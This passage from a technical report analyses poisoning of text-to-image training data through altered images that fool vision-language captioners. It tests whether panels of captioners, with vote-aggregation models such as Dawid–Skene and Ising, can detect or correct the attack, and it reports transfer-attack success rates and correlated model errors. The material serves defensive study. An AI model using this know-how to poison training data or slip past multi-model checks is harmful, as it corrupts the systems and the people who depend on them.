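A rare label needs stronger evidence. To test whether this protects rare concepts, the next table reduces the number of real cats and keeps the 10,000 statues, 125 of them altered to fool B and C.

| Real cats | Posterior for "cat" at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

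With ten real cats, the model at first labels the altered images correctly, and it would keep doing so if the developer fixed the starting rates and frequencies. But EM re-estimates them, counting each altered image as 0.09 of a cat, and 125 of these add up to about 11 cats, more than the ten real ones. The label "cat" becomes more common, A appears to miss half of the cats, and each round makes the next more favourable to the attacker. This failure matters because rare concepts also take the least poison to corrupt.

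### An odd entry in the honest captioner's record

After EM finishes, A appears to call 12.5% of cats statues, compared with about 1% for B and C. A's results on other concepts are normal. As in the case of two compromised captioners, ranking by fitted accuracy would put the only correct captioner last.

The entry is more useful as a guide to which images to inspect. It comes almost entirely from the 135 images that A labels "statue" and the other two label "cat". A person who looked at ten of them would find about nine statues. A captioner that really was bad at recognising cats would have a similar entry, so the entry alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A fourth captioner could provide more evidence.

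The symptom becomes much weaker in a larger dataset if the attacker still alters only 125 images:

| Statues | Cats | C's rate of calling statues cats, if only C is wrong | A's rate of calling cats statues, if B and C are wrong | Posterior for "cat", if B and C are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.24% | 11.1% | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.12% | 2.1% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 0.91 |

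The last two columns show the values after one update. With a million statues, nothing in A's matrix would look unusual, and only about one in nine disputed images would be altered. The model would still label the altered images "cat". However, corrupting a generator trained on so many cats would take more than 125 images, and a larger attack would leave a larger trace.

An attack that fooled a different pair of captioners on each image would also be harder to notice. In the original dataset, each captioner would appear to label about 4.3% of cats as statues after one update. The posterior for "cat" would be 0.97, almost as high as before, and no captioner would stand out.

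### Models that allow for difficult images

The obvious repair is to give every image its own difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a way to combine labels from people of unknown expertise. Their model, GLAD, estimates both the ability of each annotator and the difficulty of each image. In the form that Camuffo and colleagues give, annotator *j* labels image *i* correctly with probability

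1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ)),

where αⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ is larger for easier images. With two labels, the log-odds of a correct vote are αⱼβᵢ, which is therefore the weight of that vote.

If the three captioners have the same ability, two "cat" votes outweigh one "statue" vote for any positive β. A lower β reduces all three weights by the same factor, so the model becomes less certain but the votes still favour "cat". If β is fitted freely to the two-to-one split in the example, it falls until the votes have no weight, and the posterior for "cat" falls to 9%, the share of cats in the dataset.

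This gives the altered images the right label, but only because statues are so common. The same model would also relabel about 27 real cats on which one captioner had made an ordinary mistake. If an attacker altered images of cats so that two captioners called them statues, the model would label them statues too. If all three captioners made that mistake, their agreement would make the images look easy to label.

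Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, address a problem that seems closer to this attack. They note that most proofs about such models assume one confusion matrix for all items, and they treat the exceptions as outliers. A few altered images among thousands of ordinary ones fit that description well. But they aim to learn an image classifier from the noisy labels, and because that classifier examines the pixels, it might be vulnerable to the alterations too.

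A developer could also assess each decision after the panel has made it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this for panels of language models that judge texts. It estimates how reliable each decision is without needing the right answer, and counts the items, the judges and small changes to the input as sources of variation. The developer could adapt this to captions by rewording the prompt or compressing the image and checking whether the label changes. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that rewording would reveal little and that compression would reveal the attack only if the attacker hadn't prepared for it.

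### How often an altered image fools a second captioner

The panel fails in the example only when an altered image fools at least two captioners. Wu and colleagues found that this rarely happens with their standard attack, which targets one captioner. The attack's success rate was below 1% against captioners it did not target. They attribute this to alterations that fit the targeted captioner too closely to work on another.

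This result strongly favours a panel over a single captioner. Suppose the attacker alters the images to fool C, and each image has a 1% chance of fooling A and a 1% chance of fooling B. At most 2% of the images then fool a second captioner, so out of 125 altered images that fool C, the panel would accept two or three false labels.

To get 125 false labels past the panel, the attacker would need at least 6,250 images that fool C. That is more than half of the statues in the example, and C would appear to call about 63% of statues cats. An attack that large would show up in C's confusion matrix as clearly as a fault in C would.

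The 1% figure applies only to images altered to target a single captioner. Wu and colleagues also built an attack designed to transfer between captioners, and it succeeded far more often.

### The experiment with three captioners

The three-captioner pipeline in Wu and colleagues' experiment imitated the one for SANA, in which Xie and colleagues use four captioners, two sizes of VILA and two of InternVL2. The pipeline selects caption *i*, which has the CLIP score *c*ᵢ, with probability

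exp(*c*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how randomly the pipeline chooses a caption. Suppose a false caption scores 0.31 and two correct ones score 0.20 each. At τ = 1, the pipeline selects the false caption 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from a uniformly random choice. At τ = 0.01, it selects the false caption almost every time.

The experiment applied the attack that Wu and colleagues had prepared against CLIP filtering to the four concept pairs where mislabelling had worked best. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was then fine-tuned on the selected captions.

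| Selection | Share of altered images with a false caption | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CLIP score (τ = 0) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Most random (τ = 1) | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The generator scored 0.10 on the poisoning measure when the team fine-tuned it on clean images captioned by the same system, about the same as an unpoisoned generator. Random selection therefore removed more than half of the false captions but left much of the damage. With the highest-score rule, nearly every altered image had a false caption, yet poisoning success was below the 0.94 that the prepared attack achieved against a single captioner with compression. Wu and colleagues suggest that selecting captions by CLIP score also improved the clean part of the training data.

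These results provide little direct evidence about Dawid–Skene, because the pipeline neither took a vote nor estimated the captioners' reliability. It kept the caption with the highest score, so a single false caption could be chosen over two correct ones if the attacker had raised its score.

If both mislabelling rates came from the same altered images, however, they limit how often a majority of the captioners could have been wrong. Under the highest-score rule, 99% of the images received a false caption, so at least one captioner was wrong on each of those. The most random rule chooses a false caption at least as often as a uniform choice would, so its rate of 0.38 means that an average of at most 0.38 × 3 = 1.14 of the three captions per image were false. Subtracting 0.99 for the first false caption on each image leaves at most 0.15 additional false captions per image, so two or more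 captioners were wrong on at most 15% of the images.

A majority vote or a Dawid–Skene model might then have corrected most of the remaining 85%, if the other two captions named the true concept. But 15% of 125 images is about 19 false captions, and 25 were enough for a poisoning success of 0.58 in the earlier fine-tuning experiment. The real number may be much lower than 19. The published rates cover only the caption that the pipeline selected, so finding out would require counting how many of the three captioners were wrong about each altered image.

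## How independent are the errors of different captioners?

A panel of three captioners can correct the caption of an altered image if the alteration misleads only one of them, so the panel's value depends on how often captioners err together. Models trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same images, and an attacker can also alter an image so that it misleads several models at once. Researchers have measured these effects in separate experiments, and captioners that rarely share ordinary mistakes may still be misled by the same altered image.

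### Joint errors and effective votes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two captioners, and record each error as 1 and each correct label as 0. The covariance of the two records is the probability that both captioners err, minus *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *r* is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives the joint error rate:

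P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of language models that check the same claims.

For a larger panel, the effective number of votes is the number of independent annotators that would carry as much information. Suppose there are *n* captioners, each error record has variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

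[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent captioners, the variance would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Captioners with uncorrelated errors each count as a full vote, while those with perfectly correlated errors count as a single vote together. As the number of captioners *n* grows, the effective number of votes *m* approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes. The formula describes the noise in the average vote but not the accuracy of the majority, which also depends on how often three or more captioners err together.

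### Shared mistakes in language models

The largest studies of shared errors use text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if their wrong answers were random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even without poisoning, then, models' mistakes tend to fall on the same wrong label, whereas the simpler versions of Dawid–Skene assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels.

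Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A common language model can lead to shared errors too. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which can describe images, and the related text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

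Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the most common answer from 100 people served as the correct one. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth

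9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The published accuracy on unanimous items is 90.9%, which implies that the models all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51.

Ambiguous items explain only part of this. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also calculated the figure separately for each correct answer and got between 1.85 and 2.40. This calculation comes closest to the conditional independence that Dawid–Skene assumes. The same formula gave 5.8 votes for samples of ten human labels per item. Good results with human annotators may therefore not carry over to a panel of models.

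Dawid–Skene did not make up for the missing votes. It scored 70.7% on this task, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. On three other datasets it was between 0.1 points worse and 0.8 points better than the majority vote.

Choosing captioners from different families may do little to make their errors more independent. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the mean correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With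 another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint errors shows how this can happen. If two captioners each err on 20% of images, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated captioner errs on 26% of images, the joint rate returns to 9.8%. A developer who replaces an accurate captioner with a less correlated one can easily lose as much from lower accuracy as they gain from lower correlation.

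### Shared mistakes in vision-language models

VLMs seem to share even more of their errors. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), Bugaud compared 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about images. On the main benchmark of 20,001 questions, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters, using a measure based on the full correlation matrix. The formula above gives only about 1.7. All 17 models were wrong on 1.1% of the questions, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent, though mistakes in the answer key may explain some of these cases.

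These correlations give a rough estimate of how many independent votes a panel of captioners is worth. Three captioners from three families, with a correlation of 0.53, would be worth 1.46 votes. The four captioners in SANA's pipeline come from only two families, so at Bugaud's average correlations they would be worth only about 1.47.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. If three captioners each err on 10% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of images. If the correlation between each pair's errors is 0.53, each pair errs together on 5.8% of images. The majority is then wrong on between 5.8% and 14.2%, depending on how often all three err at once, so the vote could be less accurate than a single captioner.

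Weighting by accuracy helped only slightly in Bugaud's experiment. The weighted vote of all 17 models scored 86.7% on the main benchmark, against 86.3% for the best model. On another benchmark, the vote scored slightly below the best model. On 2.5% of the main benchmark's questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on those questions from 0 to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group that the majority already answered correctly. Across all questions, the gain is about 0.65 points and the loss about 0.72. A version that gave more weight to strong families beat the ordinary weighted vote by 0.49 points on the main benchmark, but lost 0.60 points on questions about text in images. The right grouping therefore depends on what the captions must describe.

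Asking one captioner several times does not replace asking several different captioners. Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, took 16 answers from each of seven VLMs and found that majority voting helped less when a model's answers were more correlated. When the models answered directly, as captioners usually do, voting often improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it added two to four points when they reasoned step by step first. Large models gained least because they gave nearly the same answer every time.

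All these figures come from questions with a known answer, many of them harder than naming the main object in a photograph. The correlation for a specific error, such as calling statues cats, could be higher or lower. Bugaud's measure also counts two models as wrong together when they give different wrong answers, which would do less harm in a caption vote than giving the same wrong answer.

### The role of the image encoder

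Most VLMs use an image encoder to turn pixels into numbers and a language model to write text from those numbers. When captioners make the same ordinary errors, the evidence suggests that the cause is mostly in the steps after the encoder. Similar encoders could also contribute, since many are versions of CLIP or were trained in a similar way.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 images to look inside LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL for evidence of the correct object and of properties such as its colour. They estimate that the model had encoded the evidence needed for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, so a better encoder would not directly fix those errors.

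Different models also tend to overlook the same things. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's answer changed. Six VLMs tended to ignore the blur on the same images, with a mean rank correlation of 0.40 between models. The correlation was 0.51 within model families and still 0.37 across families, which used different encoders.

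On 83 of the images where blurring made little difference, a simple classifier trained on each encoder's output could distinguish blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time. The model's preferred answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases, so the encoder's output contained information about the blur that mostly didn't affect the language model's answer. An answer that is insensitive to blurring can still be correct, and on one benchmark the least sensitive answers were more accurate. But Zhang gives six examples in which three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence.

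Two captioners with different encoders may still share many ordinary errors, especially if their language models are related. The encoder seems to matter more for altered images, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it explains the largest difference between captioners in their transfer experiment.

### Altered images that transfer

The attack that Wu and colleagues designed to transfer did much better against unfamiliar captioners than their basic one, although the attacker had no access to the captioners under test:

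| Captioner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| BLIP-3 | 81% |
| LLaVA | 73% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% |
| CogVLM | 19% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that CogVLM resisted because its newer encoder, trained differently, has less in common with the encoders available to the attacker. Similarly, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images transfer better to related models than to models with a different architecture. But CogVLM is only one case, and it is not resistant in general. When the attacker had full access to it, the basic attack fooled it about as often as it fooled the other two.

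The transferable attack still succeeded 77% of the time after compression, which had stopped the basic attack completely. A generator fine-tuned on the images that had fooled Microsoft's captioner failed on the target concepts 82% of the time, compared with 73% for one fine-tuned on the images that had fooled Google's.

More recent attacks transfer much better. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on 24 models without access to any of them. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, compared with 36.2% for an attack from 2025. Even against the most resistant of the 24, ByteDance's Seed 2.0, it succeeded on 49.2% of the images.

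The results still show some effect of how closely a captioner is related to the models available to the attacker. The attack succeeded most often against LLaVA v1.6 (95.5%), whose CLIP encoder is related to those models. But it also succeeded 83.2% of the time against Qwen 3.5, from a family that trains its own encoders. A different encoder seems to offer much less protection against this attack than CogVLM's encoder did against the earlier one.

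When Nie and colleagues halved the largest change allowed to any pixel, the attack's average success on six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning didn't reliably help the models resist the attack, and on GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised its success from 64% to 70%.

The two papers define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues required the caption to name the false concept and leave out the true one. Nie and colleagues had a language model compare the caption of the altered image with the caption of the picture the attacker wanted the captioner to describe instead. They counted a similarity score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a success.

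This looser test can accept captions that would make poor poison. In one example, a photograph of a motorboat was altered to look like sheep in a field. Claude 4.6 described sheep in the back of a truck with a boat on top. If the true label were "boat", this caption would fail Wu and colleagues' test because it still mentions a boat. Success rates fell as Nie and colleagues raised the threshold, and many were close to zero at the strictest settings.

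### When two of three captioners are wrong

For a panel of three, the important figure is how often an altered image fools at least two captioners. If it fools them independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, this happens with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

The three products each count the images that fool all three captioners, so the last term removes the two extra counts.

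Unless the captioners' errors are independent, their separate attack success rates only give a range for how many images have a false majority. For Wu and colleagues' open captioners, the rates for LLaVA and BLIP-3 are 73% and 81%. These add up to 154%, so at least 54% of the images must fool both. All three rates add up to 173 wrong captions per 100 images, and a false majority needs at least two wrong captions, so no more than about 87% of images can have one.

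The last two columns of the table give the results of the same reasoning for other panels. These values are calculated from the published rates, on the assumption that each rate would hold for the same set of images.

| Panel and attack | Success against each captioner | At least two wrong, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, BLIP-3, CogVLM (Wu and colleagues) | 73%, 81%, 19% | 66% | 54–87% |
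| CogVLM, Microsoft, Google (Wu and colleagues) | 19%, 42%, 45% | 28% | 3–53% |
| GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 (2025 attack) | 29%, 43%, 38% | 30% | 5–55% |
| GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 (Nie and colleagues) | 77%, 82%, 81% | 90% | 70–100% |
| Seed 2.0, MiMo V2.5, MiniMax M3 (Nie and colleagues) | 49%, 62%, 65% | 63% | 38–88% |

The open captioners do better as a panel than LLaVA or BLIP-3 alone if the attack fools them independently, but they do far worse than CogVLM alone because the two weaker captioners outvote it. Dawid–Skene might not correct this, because it could treat the captioner that was right as the unreliable one, as in the example of the altered statues. The developer could not safely have relied on CogVLM alone either, since an attacker who expected that could have targeted it directly.

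If the errors of GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 were independent, their majority vote would be wrong on about 90% of the altered images, which is worse than any of the three alone. Voting makes labels more accurate only when the voters are usually right, and all three are usually wrong against Nie and colleagues' attack. Against the 2025 attack, the same panel did about as well as its best member and better than the other two.

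Independent errors therefore help the defender when the attack is weak and the attacker when it is strong. Nie and colleagues' attack would produce a false majority on 90% of images if the three captioners erred independently, but on 81% if the images that fooled them overlapped as much as possible. For the weaker 2025 attack, the same overlap would raise the figure from 30% to 38%.

Two wrong captioners don't always give the same wrong label, particularly under Nie and colleagues' looser definition of success. They altered a photograph of a toy fire engine to look like geese on water. GPT 5.4 mentioned ducks, Claude 4.6 mentioned Canada geese, and Gemini 3.1 mentioned a duck. If ducks and geese were separate labels, "duck" would win by two votes to one. If three captioners gave three different labels, the developer could discard the image. The figures for Nie and colleagues' attack may therefore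 overstate how often captioners would agree on a false label. Wu and colleagues' stricter definition largely avoids this problem because a caption had to name the attacker's chosen concept to count as a success.

Neither paper reports how often the same image fooled two or more captioners, and no other published study appears to do so. Nie and colleagues do show examples of many models failing on the same image. In one, all 19 models whose captions are shown described an altered photograph of an ostrich as people riding an elephant.

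Multiplying the attack's success rates against those 19 models gives about 1.5%, so roughly 15 of the 1,000 test images would fool all of them even if the failures were independent. Such examples are therefore not evidence of correlation by themselves. Researchers could measure the correlation from the captions already collected for the published rates.

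## Can the panel's own labels reveal that its errors are linked?

When an alteration fools two of three captioners, the Dawid–Skene model treats the third as the unreliable one and still fits the votes well. Whether the labels reveal that errors are linked depends mainly on the number of captioners.

### Counting frequencies and parameters

With two labels and three captioners, the votes give seven free frequencies and the Dawid–Skene model has seven parameters. The model can therefore usually match the observed frequencies exactly, whether or not the captioners' errors are independent. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the estimates from three medical tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

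In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) describe a study in which three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. According to the fitted model, reader 2 missed 36% of cases, compared with about 24% for the other two, and had more false alarms. Reader 2 may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes, and three readers' votes can't show which explanation is right.

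A fourth captioner raises the number of free frequencies to 15 and the number of parameters to nine. The six surplus frequencies allow a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the observed frequencies with those the fitted model predicts. They also leave room for pair terms, extra parameters that describe how much more often two captioners err together than independence predicts.

| Captioners | Free frequencies | Parameters with independent errors | With one term per pair | With one term per pair and label |
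|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

The last two columns are calculated. A model with more parameters than free frequencies has no unique solution, so a panel of three is too small to estimate any pair terms without outside assumptions. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) likewise puts the minimum for classical methods at four tests.

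Extra labels add frequencies faster than parameters. For three annotators and three labels, Walter and Irwig count 26 free frequencies and 20 parameters. The altered-statue example had a third label, "other", so a misfit could in principle show up. But the spare frequencies are weak evidence because they mostly describe the few images on which some captioner voted "other".

### Adding a fourth captioner to the example

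The earlier dataset had 1,000 cats and 10,000 statues, 125 of them altered. Suppose the developer adds captioner D, with the same ordinary error rates as the others, and the alterations fool only B and C. On each altered image, B and C then vote "cat" while A and D vote "statue". The figures for this example are again calculated.

If all errors were independent, unaltered images would produce this split about once:

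1,000 × 0.01² × 0.95² + 9,875 × 0.95² × 0.01² = 0.09 + 0.89 = 0.98.

The dataset contains about 126 such images. Even after EM re-estimates the error rates, starting from the vote shares, the fitted model predicts only about 14, so the developer can see that the model is wrong.

The split doesn't show which pair is wrong. B and C may have made the same mistake about statues, or A and D may have made the same mistake about cats:

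| | B and C share an error | A and D share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed images show | statues | cats |
| Cats in the dataset | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| Accuracy of A and D on cats | 95% | 84% |
| Accuracy of B and C on statues | 94% | 95% |

Both explanations fit the votes about equally well if the model includes a term for the linked pair. The Dawid–Skene model has no such term, so the wrong explanation fits better. If the disputed images were cats, A and D would each call 12% of cats statues, and independent errors would coincide on about 0.12² × 1,125 = 16 cats. If the images were statues, independent errors by B and C would coincide on only about five, as in the panel of three. Both numbers are far below the observed 126, but 16 is closer. EM gives the altered images a posterior of 0.92 for "cat", although half the panel labelled them correctly.

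The warning also weakens as the dataset grows. With a million statues, 100,000 cats and still only 125 altered images, chance would produce this split about 99 times, so the total of about 224 would still be a clear excess. With a hundred times as many statues and cats, chance would produce about 9,900 cases, give or take 100, and the extra 125 would not stand out from that variation.

Real captioners also share ordinary mistakes. If B's and C's errors on unaltered images of statues had a correlation of 0.5, close to what Bugaud measured between model families, both would mislabel about 50 of 10,000 as cats. A surplus of two-against-two splits is therefore a reason to look at the images, but not proof that anyone has altered them.

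### Looking for the pair that agrees too much

One way to look for linked errors is to compute the residual correlation for each pair of captioners, which is the observed correlation between their votes minus the correlation that the fitted Dawid–Skene model predicts. A value well above zero means that the model doesn't fully explain the pair's agreement, which suggests that the two share errors.

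In the example, this test flags the wrong pair. Under the fit that EM reaches, the residual correlation is about 0.10 for A and D and only 0.01 for B and C. The fit treats the altered images as cats, which accounts for the agreement between B and C but not for how often A and D both called those images statues.

This is typical, according to the simulations in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. The study covered 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, sample size and strength of dependence, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. Each dataset had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 had linked errors. Residual correlations correctly flagged that pair in 12.1% of the datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

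In one of its settings, all four tests are 90% accurate, so independent errors would make any two agree 82% of the time. Linked errors raise agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The fitted model nearly matches this, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. It then predicts only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which actually agree 82% of the time, so those two wrongly appear to be the linked pair.

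More data made this worse. The method wrongly flagged the unlinked pair in 47% of datasets with 500 patients and 80% of those with 5,000. It worked in some settings where the unlinked tests were much more accurate than the linked ones, but a developer can't know in advance that the captioners an attacker has fooled are also the less accurate ones.

Tests of overall fit were more useful, detecting a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets, depending on the method. But linked errors are only one possible cause of a poor fit. Walter and Irwig point out that annotators whose accuracy changes over time can also cause one. A captioner's accuracy might change if the developer changed its prompt halfway through the dataset.

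### Grouping captioners through their covariances

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, look for linked annotators without fitting the independent model first. They start from the covariance between the votes of each pair. If two captioners err independently, and each vote counts as 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise, the covariance is

*r*ᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ,

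where π is the share of cats and *d*ᵢ is how much more often captioner *i* says "cat" for a cat than for a statue. With four independent captioners, it follows that

*r*(A,B) × *r*(C,D) = *r*(A,C) × *r*(B,D) = *r*(A,D) × *r*(B,C),

because each product contains all four values of *d* once. In the four-captioner example, the first two products are 0.0052 and the last is 0.0060. The errors of A and D, or those of B and C, must therefore be linked.

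To find which captioners belong together, Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by summing the differences between such products over all the other captioners. With only four captioners, the scores for A and D and for B and C are always equal, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs. With a fifth captioner that the alterations don't mislead, the score for B and C is three times that of any other pair.

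Even this doesn't prove that B and C are wrong. The votes would be the same if the 125 images showed cats and the other three captioners had all called them statues. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that different group structures can describe the same votes. Choosing between the two explanations here requires an assumption, such as that most captioners are right about each image.

Once the method has found the groups, it treats each as a set of imperfect copies of one hidden source. It estimates each source's labels, then combines them using a method for independent annotators. Two captioners with the same weakness therefore count more like one vote. The table compares this method with others on data from a competition to detect cancer mutations, to which laboratories contributed about a hundred classifiers. Each figure is the average of the error rates on the two labels, in per cent.

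| Dataset | Best single classifier | Majority vote | Independent model with EM | Grouped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| S2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Each time, the grouped model performed best of the three ways of combining classifiers. But a hundred classifiers provide far more pairs to compare than a panel of captioners does. The method also puts each captioner in exactly one group, so it would fit poorly if an attack fooled captioners A and B on some images and B and C on others.

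### Hidden types within a label

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, take a different approach. Their model, EBCC, divides the items with each true label into hidden types and gives every annotator separate error rates for each type. Within a type the errors are independent, so the probability of a set of votes on an image with true label *k* has the form

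Σₘ *w*(*k*, *m*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *m*, *y*ⱼ),

where *w*(*k*, *m*) is the share of type *m* among images with that label. If blurred statues form one type, several captioners may often be wrong on it together, which correlates their errors across statues as a whole.

This can describe altered images very well. Ordinary statues would form one type, and altered statues, which B and C almost always label "cat", would form another. Li and colleagues compared ten methods on 17 crowdsourcing datasets, and EBCC had the highest average accuracy.

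However, the likelihood depends only on how common each type is and how captioners vote on it. The predicted frequencies are the same whether the model treats the altered images as "a strange type of statue" or "a strange type of cat". Their class therefore depends on the prior, which usually assumes that captioners tend to be right. That assumption favours neither label when the panel splits two against two, and it favours the wrong label when two of three captioners are wrong.

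### Modelling the pairs directly

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of annotators. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnetic particles that tend to line up with one another. If *x*ⱼ is 1 when annotator *j* votes for label 1 and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label *y*, is proportional to

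exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(*y*)*x*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ(*y*)*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ),

where the second sum covers each pair once. The *h* terms describe each annotator's tendency to vote for label 1. A positive *W* makes it more likely that both members of a pair vote for label 1, and a negative *W* makes it less likely. If every *W* is zero, the formula reduces to independent errors.

An example from the paper shows how much the pair terms can matter. Annotators 1 and 3 tend to agree, annotator 2 tends to differ from both, and the two labels are equally common. The votes on one item are 0, 1 and 1.

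| | If the true label is 0 | If the true label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 votes 0 | 0.085 | 0.720 |
| Annotator 2 votes 1 | 0.028 | 0.383 |
| Annotator 3 votes 1 | 0.980 | 0.255 |
| Product, assuming independence | 0.0023 | 0.0702 |
| True probability of all three votes | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |

A developer who assumed independence would multiply the first three rows and give label 1 a posterior of 0.0702/(0.0702 + 0.0023) = 0.968. The true probability is 0.0002/(0.0048 + 0.0002), which is 0.038 when computed from the unrounded values. Both calculations use the exact individual error rates, but the first is wrong because annotators 1 and 3 almost never split in this way when the true label is 1.

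The example is extreme. Annotators 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right on both labels, and these votes occur on only about 0.25% of items. Accuracy across all eight vote patterns, calculated from the paper's probabilities, is 86.2% for the correct model and 83.8% for the one that assumes independence. Ignoring dependence can therefore make the answer on a particular item badly wrong and overconfident while lowering overall accuracy by only a few points.

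The paper also tests the model on real judgements from six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The weighted vote in the table assumes independence and estimates the weights with EM, as Dawid–Skene does for two labels.

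| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same pair terms for both labels | Ising, separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The version with separate pair terms beat the weighted vote by seven or eight percentage points on each task, a much larger gain than weighting alone achieved. The models learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items without using the correct answers. This result is the best evidence so far that modelling dependence can improve labels from a panel of AI models, though these judges were not under attack.

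An attack that makes statues look like cats links the captioners' errors on statues but not on cats, so statues and cats need separate pair terms. By the earlier count, this requires at least five captioners when there are two labels.

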